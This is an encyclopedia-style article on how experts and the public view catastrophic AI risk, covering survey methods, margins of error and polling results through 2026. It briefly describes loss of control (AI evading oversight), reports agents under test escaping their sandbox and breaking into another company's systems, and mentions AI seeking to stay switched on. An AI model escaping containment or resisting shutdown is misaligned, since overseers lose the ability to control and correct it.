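# Public support for AI safety concerns and the gap between expert and lay opinion

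## Who the experts are, what they warn of, and how opinion is measured

Public support for AI safety concerns is the extent to which people outside the field of artificial intelligence share a worry held by some people in it, that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm through loss of human control, misuse or accident. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced this worry in the middle of the twentieth century. It stayed mostly a specialists' topic until 2023, when chatbots had made the technology familiar and well-known researchers began to sign public warnings. AI specialists, meaning people who research or build AI, disagree about how serious the danger is. Since 2023, pollsters have asked these specialists, workers and the general public versions of that question.

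Legislators usually don't act on a warning from a few specialists until it has wider support. People may never hear the warning, may hear it and not believe it, or may believe it but vote based on other issues. Telling which of these is happening requires knowing which danger a poll covered, which "experts" a headline refers to, and how much weight poll answers deserve.

### Four worries that often go by one name

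People who tell a pollster they are worried about AI may be thinking of losing their job, fraud using cloned voices, an AI that nobody can switch off, or human extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, groups the risks by how the harm comes about. Its categories are malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks, which come from the wide deployment of capable AI across society and the economy.

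Job loss is a systemic risk because it can happen without malice or technical failure. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still put a translator out of work. Economists disagree about how severe the losses will be. Some expect new kinds of work to replace the old, while others argue that machines able to outdo people at nearly every task would push down both wages and employment. That would be serious, but it falls outside AI safety concern as defined above.

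Misuse is the use of a working AI system by someone with bad intentions. Examples range from scams and fake intimate images to cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The evidence is strongest for this category of risk, at least for the less severe harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the harm, rates the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud as strong.

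Loss of control is the most disputed of the four. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require three conditions. The systems would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist countermeasures. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, either because someone instructed them to or because training gave them goals their developers didn't intend. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for instance with access to power grids, money or computing infrastructure. Experts who disagree about the overall risk tend to disagree about one or more of these conditions.

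Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, though researchers had seen rudimentary versions in laboratory tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That was a failure of control, but it does not meet the definition because people could still stop the agents.

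Unlike the other three, extinction is an outcome, and it could result from misuse, such as an engineered virus, or from loss of control, such as an AI system that disempowered humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Surveys also tend to group extinction with slightly less final outcomes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the usual meaning of existential risk, which covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, and another estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause it. The first wording leaves much more room for misuse than the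 second.

These distinctions matter politically because the risks call for different remedies. Retraining and unemployment insurance help people who lose their jobs but would not stop a rogue AI system, and keeping dangerous biological information out of chatbots would do neither. A majority "worried about AI" could therefore consist of several minorities who want different laws.

### Who counts as an expert

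No register of AI experts exists, so every researcher who surveys them has to decide whom to write to.

Surveys of AI experts usually sample authors at AI conferences, because their names are public and other researchers have reviewed their work. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed such authors since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its latest wave, from 2024. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading outlets for AI research, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. Most authors at such venues work on improving AI's performance at some task, and few study its dangers full time. Grace and colleagues also caution that expertise in AI research does not make their respondents good at forecasting, or at judging the politics and economics on which the outcome also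 depends.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, defined experts more broadly in 2024. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, its staff listed speakers and authors at 21 conferences. Some were technical, others dealt with ethics and social effects, and several were business events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York. Only people living in the United States qualified. Pew's "AI experts" may therefore include people who sell AI to banks and social scientists who study biased algorithms. Two surveys of "experts" may disagree because they sampled different kinds of people.

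Staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, are a much smaller group. They see systems months before anyone else, which gives their testimony weight. Their salaries and shares also depend on the technology, so some critics suspect them of playing down the danger, and others suspect them of exaggerating the power of their own product. Outside pollsters have no list of these employees to sample from, so the public hears mainly from those who choose to speak through essays, resignations and open letters.

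Safety specialists are AI specialists whose main work is preventing catastrophic harm. They work in companies, universities and independent institutes, so the category overlaps with the others. They know the arguments best, but many took up the work because those arguments had already persuaded them, so their level of worry is a poor guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks. People have disagreed about how many of them answer the conference surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace grants that they are probably more likely to reply than others, but argues that they can make up no more than about a tenth of respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and nearly every safety specialist would say so.

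Forecasters claim expertise in prediction itself. "Superforecasters" are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, where organisers score predictions against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such tournaments, treats them as a separate group from subject experts and the public, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is some evidence of judgement about AI over decades, but nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts.

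The results of forecasting surveys can be misread. No one can check today which description of the world in 2030 will prove right, so the institute asked members of its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Their answers were forecasts of opinion, but the institute first reported them as plain probabilities. It corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

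### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks by questioning a small part of it. If people are picked at random and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, the sample will resemble the population apart from errors whose size statisticians can calculate. Pew comes close to this with what is called a probability-based sample. It mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, and in each household the adult with the next birthday takes part. Panel members then answer surveys online, or by telephone if they prefer.

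In an opt-in panel, volunteers sign up, often for small rewards, and the polling firm weights their answers afterwards. If people without a degree make up half as large a share of the sample as of the country, each of their answers counts double. YouGov, which supplied the public sample for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), runs panels like this. They are cheap and fast, and they work well for many questions. But weighting can correct only for traits the firm has measured. People who join online panels probably spend more time on the internet than others of the same age and education, and that could well affect their views of AI.

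Pollsters calculate the margin of error they report from the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share saying yes and n is the number of respondents. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a question and 50% say yes, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/1,000, or about 1.58 percentage points. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 1.58, or about 3.1 points. The true figure therefore plausibly lies between 47% and 53%.

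Smaller groups have larger margins of error. For 250 young adults within the same poll, the margin is 6.2 points. The margin on the change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. Weighting also reduces precision. For the 5,410 adults in Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, the formula gives a margin of 1.3 points, but Pew reports 1.6.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. It doesn't account for people who declined to answer, and most people decline. Of the panel members Pew invited to that survey, 91% responded, but the cumulative response rate is 3% after counting people who ignored the original letter or later dropped out. Pew can use census figures to weight the respondents to resemble the country's population, but no such benchmark exists for experts. Pew's survey of 1,013 experts, roughly one in eight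 of those it emailed, has a stated margin of 3.1 points. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, however, researcher Brian Kennedy says the results represent only the experts who replied.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, though women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Comparisons like these can rule out an imbalance in sex or place of study, but they cannot directly rule out one in opinion because nobody knows what the other 85% think.

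Even a perfect sample can give misleading answers, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. Many of them would agree both that "AI could one day threaten humanity" and that "fears about AI threatening humanity are exaggerated." A pollster who offers only the first statement will therefore overstate concern. One remedy is to give each statement to a random half of the sample, and another is to make people choose between the two.

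A deeper problem is that respondents may have no opinion until they are asked. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been slowly changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held steady views and the rest were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the same instability in people who did have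 views.

If Converse is right, pollsters should make it easy to say "don't know", as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* did on almost every question. If Achen is right, they should write clearer questions. AI Impacts tests its questions by having trial respondents think aloud as they answer. Both problems are likely on a subject as new to most people as loss of control, so a single percentage from a single poll deserves little trust.

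### Belief, worry, support and salience

Suppose the sample is good and the opinions are real. A poll may still be measuring any of four things.

Belief is a judgement that a harm is likely. Worry is how much the prospect troubles someone, and it depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how probable it is. A person can worry a great deal about a catastrophe they consider only 2% likely, or be sure that AI will destroy jobs and not mind because they are about to retire. Many survey questions don't separate belief from worry. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that a high rating might mean the researchers thought the scenario likely, disastrous, or both.

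Support for a policy is a separate measure of opinion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still favour mandatory safety tests, just as people who don't expect a fire favour fire codes. Respondents also give up nothing by saying yes, and pollsters seldom mention the policy's drawbacks.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, whichever side they take. Pollsters measure it by asking an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", or by having people rank issues. Asking "How important is AI safety to you?" works much less well, because respondents can call every issue important.

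Suppose a voter, Dana, tells a pollster that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe in her lifetime, that this worries her a great deal, and that she strongly supports a law requiring safety tests before companies release new models. She means all three answers. But if 100 points are divided among the issues that decide her vote, rent gets 45, the cost of health care 35, schools 15 and AI 5. One candidate agrees with her on AI and schools, for a total of 20 points. The other has never mentioned AI but agrees with her on rent and health care, for a total of 80, so Dana votes for that candidate.

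Convincing her that AI is even more dangerous would change this only if she also moved points from rent and health care to AI. Her five points for AI could still decide her vote if the candidates agreed on everything else she cared about.

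## How worried AI specialists are

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, but most also give at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at AI conferences, 68% thought machines that outperform people at every task would be more likely to bring good than harm. But 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or higher, and so did 48% of the optimists.

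### What conference authors answered

Grace's team asked about catastrophe in four ways. Every respondent got the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Chance of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once machines can outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
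| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

People asked about extinction from loss of control (the last row) gave a median twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI advances in general, as they had in 2022. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a particular cause may make a disaster seem more probable by making it easier to imagine. The format of the question probably matters too. For the first row, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may be why the mean is so much lower.

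The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 16.2%, and the two highest answers account for three-quarters of it. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19% and the median would stay at 5%. "Researchers put the risk at 16%" would be a poor description of this group, since seven of the nine gave a lower figure.

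Grace's team ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question about AI advances was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a few respondents in a hundred change their answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the wording. In the new wave, the share was 51% for the three extinction questions combined.

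The spread is more informative than either average. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for December 2024: a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Few researchers treat the risk as zero, so Hanania goes a little too far when he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, but a layperson looking for a consensus number won't find one in these answers.

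These answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the break-in at Hugging Face. In the one more recent poll, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents had preferred slower progress and 38% faster. The questions differ, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so these results are not evidence of a large shift.

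Conference authors also worried more about other risks than about extinction. In 2023, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and about 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality.

### Who replied, and how literally to take them

The response rate was already low in 2023, at 15%, and fell to 10% in 2024. Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that such rates are normal, citing an analysis of 199 online surveys that suggests a response rate of around 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. This is a weak defence because a normal response rate can still produce a skewed sample.

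Her better argument is that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the result was not caused by less worried people quitting in annoyance. One imbalance in the sample would tend to understate concern, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to reply and gave a higher median, 10%.

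All this makes it hard to attribute the 5% median to safety specialists, but they could have had more effect on the mean. If a tenth of the respondents were safety specialists who answered 50% on average, they would have raised the mean from about 12% to 16%.

Another objection is that respondents may not mean their numbers literally. Someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely may write "5%" when 0.01% would be closer to their view. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues answer that AI researchers are more used to numbers, and that the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave higher figures. Both points weaken the objection, but only running the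 same experiment on AI researchers would settle it.

The same survey gives another reason for caution. In the 2024 wave, researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but at every occupation only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers running the survey have no good explanation for the 56-year gap. People whose answers change that much with the wording are not reporting a worked-out forecast. Grace herself calls the figures rough guesses, but says they are enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and the surveys do support that claim.

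### Catastrophes smaller than extinction

Specialists give higher numbers when asked about nearer and smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries, including policy advisers and technical researchers, in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

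For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might do by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparably large damage to things like democracy and privacy. This is a much lower bar than extinction. Hurricane Katrina, for example, passed the financial threshold in 2005.

If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and for people using AI in cyberattacks and weapons (21%). The panel gave 18% for concentration of power, about 17% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, 16.6% for the race between developers, and 12.8% for false information. Environmental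 harm, inequality and unemployment, and failures of governance were also above 10%.

When participants then assumed that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, every estimate fell. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and concentration of power (11%). The estimate for conflicting goals fell to 9% and the one for the race between developers to 7%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The description of this second scenario was deliberately brief, so participants may have had quite different policies in mind, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

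Adding these percentages up would be wrong because one event, such as a large cyberattack, could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. They acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than specialists in general, since some participants nominated themselves and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths.

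Even this panel did not agree on what to worry about. Participants could each name three top concerns, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%.

### The people who work on safety

Safety specialists give the highest figures of any group. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and at least one respondent thought extinction unlikely and had mainly disempowerment in mind.

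These 59 people are an even narrower group than safety specialists in general. The organisers chose whom to invite, and critics within the field complained that they favoured one school of thought. Attendees then chose whether to share their answers. The shared answers are a fair indication of what prominent people in that circle believe.

A self-selected group can give high estimates of existential risk from AI without having any expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a median answer in the 40–60% range beforehand, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience's question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and the wording and date differed somewhat, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably worried already.

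Employees of frontier AI companies who speak in public may be unusual in the same way. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### Why specialists disagree

Researchers may differ in how worried they are because they disagree about when machines will overtake people. A researcher who expects this in five years has little time to make the machines safe, while one who expects it in fifty can hope that somebody will have solved the problem by then. Some evidence supports this explanation. Researchers educated in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than others did, and their median estimate of the risk was twice as high.

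But timing can't explain most of the disagreement about risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which Grace's respondents gave even odds of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047, but their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed. Among the 59 safety leaders, the correlation between a person's expected date and their estimate of the risk was −0.25, so differences in timing would account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

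Familiarity with the arguments may also help explain why experts disagree. In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Severin Field examined this more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

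Safety specialists may conclude that their colleagues would worry more if they read more, but people may equally read about a danger because it already worries them. The two surveys don't show which explanation is right. In 2023, however, 55% of researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The same split divides the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%, and asked how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. Yoshua Bengio told *The Wall Street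 Journal* in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He fears systems that acquire a goal of preserving themselves, and founded an organisation to build AI with no goals of its own. Yann LeCun told the same newspaper in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He thinks today's language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

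Most conference authors fall between them. In 2023, 57% thought that getting advanced AI to do what people actually want was harder than other problems in the field. Yet taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven possible AI traits that the median respondent considered less likely than not by 2043.

Specialists also disagree about whether a hostile system could do the damage. In the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, said that a much smarter AI could trick someone into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that a design isn't enough, because the temperature, the sequence of steps and the surroundings all have to be right, and that the attempt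 would more likely fail.

The assumption that AI will become so much smarter is disputed. It often depends on AI systems improving their own successors at an accelerating pace. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that existing systems improve parts of themselves within limits set by people, and that this is far from a self-sustaining process. The median researcher in 2023 thought the argument for such an acceleration was about as likely to be right as wrong.

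Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. A forecast of extinction fits that standard poorly, because nobody would be left to record that it had come true. But some of the steps leading to extinction can be tested, such as whether AI systems evade their developers' controls. Several safety specialists have become more worried as systems have improved. One is Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

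## How worried the public is, and how the wording of a question changes the answer

In one poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but in another only 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. The first result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the second from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both appeared in autumn 2026, so a change in opinion can't explain the 40-point gap, which comes mostly from the difference between the questions.

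### The main polls

The pollsters in the table below recruited their respondents in different ways. The ABC poll used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a probability-based sample. NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, also recruits its panel at random. It ran the Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* and Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, detailed in Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

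CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and a Yahoo poll covered in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) both drew their respondents from YouGov's opt-in panels. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* was also online, as was a Politico poll by the London firm Public First, covered in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) presented a survey of registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

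| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Autumn 2026; US adults, probability-based | How high is the risk of each of these from the growth of AI? | High risk: hacking of secure systems 73%, loss of many jobs 65%, human extinction 33% |
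| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults online | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults online | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults, opt-in | Do you worry that AI will harm people on its own, or that people will use it to harm others? | Most worry about the first, and more about the second |
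| AP-NORC | Autumn 2026; US adults, probability-based | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Likely 27% |
| Chapman University | 7–21 April 2026; 1,221 US adults, interviewed online by NORC | How afraid are you of AI harming politics, or the economy? | Afraid or very afraid: politics 51.9%, economy 49.7% |
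| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults, opt-in | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | Somewhat or very likely 53% |

In Chapman's results, AI's harm to politics ranked third among fears, behind corrupt officials and a new world war and just ahead of a loved one becoming seriously ill. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* points out that both AI fears in the top ten are about politics and the economy as a whole. Neither is about extinction or fits the definition of AI safety concern very well.

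### Why extinction worry can be 27%, 33%, 53% or 73%

Much of the difference comes from which answers are counted. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the "somewhat concerned" with the "very concerned", who make up 38%. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* explains that Politico's headline figure of 63% includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate risk". In that poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. If we count only the strongest answers, the three polls taken or published in September and October 2026 give 33%, 37% and 38%, which is close agreement for three pollsters using different words.

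The questions also measure different things, since Quinnipiac asked about worry and Ipsos about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and Ipsos that the risk isn't high. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and a person can agree with that without thinking extinction is likely.

The two polls that asked about likelihood still differ, with 53% for Yahoo and 27% for The Argument. The Argument's poll came seven months later, so rising concern can't explain the gap. It sampled registered voters, who tend to be older and better educated than adults in general. Yahoo's respondents rated a series of predictions about AI, some hopeful and some frightening, and a majority called each of the five reported predictions likely. Agreement bias would raise every figure in such a list, including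 the one for the end of humanity. Nobody has tested the two versions on random halves of one sample, so any estimate of how much each difference matters is a guess.

The other risks on the list also affect how people rate extinction. ABC's respondents judged it alongside hacking and job losses, which they could already read about in the news, and extinction may look remote by comparison. A person asked only about extinction has no other risk on the list to compare it with.

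Comparisons over time go wrong for the same reasons. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that in a May 2023 Quinnipiac poll, 54% of Americans said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. The difference between that 54% and the 73% in 2026 doesn't show that fear rose by 19 points, because the 2023 question made people choose between threat and help. Someone who expected AI to be mostly helpful but still worried about the worst case would have been counted in the 73% but not in the 54%. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which a large majority, 61%, already believed AI could threaten civilization.

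Middle options have a similar effect on milder questions. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. In March, YouGov (2026) let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did, while 47% said they would be negative. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were unsure or gave no answer. So somewhere between 39% and 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, depending on how easy the question makes it to avoid taking a side.

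The same thing happens when people are asked about their own lives. ABC's respondents split almost evenly between AI being good for them personally (50%) and bad (49%). In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, a poll of registered voters from April 2026, 30% said AI hurt their personal lives, 26% said it helped, and 43% said it made no difference. Many of ABC's respondents may therefore have chosen good or bad even though AI has hardly affected them.

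### Answers that seem to contradict each other

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of Americans said AI would likely keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. In the same poll, 63% said AI would likely become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so some people must have said both.

Picture 100 respondents. Sixty-one call the first prediction likely, and 39 don't. Sixty-three call the second one likely. Even if all 39 of the people who rejected the first prediction are among them, the other 24 have to come from the 61 who accepted it. So at least 24% called both likely:

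61 + 63 − 100 = 24

This is a minimum, and the true overlap could be as high as 61%. If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, it would be about 38% (0.61 × 0.63). The actual overlap can't be worked out from the published totals. YouGov (2025) reports a margin of error of 3.1 points for the survey, so the minimum itself could be a few points higher or lower.

The figures don't prove that these people have no real opinion. "Somewhat likely" is vague enough that someone who gives each prediction a 40% chance could choose it for both without contradiction. Others may think that an AI could be so good at breaking into computers and copying itself that no one could stop it, while remaining worse than people at most other things. But the overlap could also come from agreement bias, or from people answering without a real opinion.

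Agreeing with both a favorable and an unfavorable statement about AI is suspicious only if the two contradict each other. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 69.5% of American adults expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. At least 21% therefore expected both, and they are very probably right. In the summer of 2026, YouGov (2026) showed people five statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV and from leaders and critics of the AI industry. Majorities agreed with most of the statements, including some for the technology and some against it. Agreement bias would produce this pattern, but a person can also consistently agree with the pope that AI doesn't know what love is (83% did) and that it can help relieve suffering (61%).

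Stable totals don't show that people have firm views either, because equal numbers may have switched in each direction. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September 2026 in how many people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but only repeated interviews with the same people, like Converse's, could show whether individuals changed their answers. Until someone runs such interviews with questions about loss of control, the safest reading is that the strong answers (about a third of the public) are more likely than the "somewhat" answers to reflect settled worry.

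### Polls that advocates pay for

Some of the best-known figures come from organisations that want stricter laws. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans in September 2023. Vox reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. The survey also included five versions of the argument that it is better for America to build such systems than for China to, and a majority rejected each one. For example, 67% would restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China, while 14% disagreed.

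Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. The question gave people frightening examples and asked only whether the harm could happen. Even so, 20% were unsure and 63% said yes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

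A sponsor's interest in the result is a reason to check a poll's wording and compare its findings with those of pollsters without that interest. On the choice between safety and speed, the findings are similar. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the world. In December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to keep ahead of countries like China.

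These questions make people choose, though, and hardly anyone wants to reject an option described as "safely and responsibly". When pollsters ask only about the race, many Americans say it matters too. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. CBS found that most Americans thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. A politician who promised both safety and a US lead would agree with most of the public, at least as long as the two goals didn't conflict.

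### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

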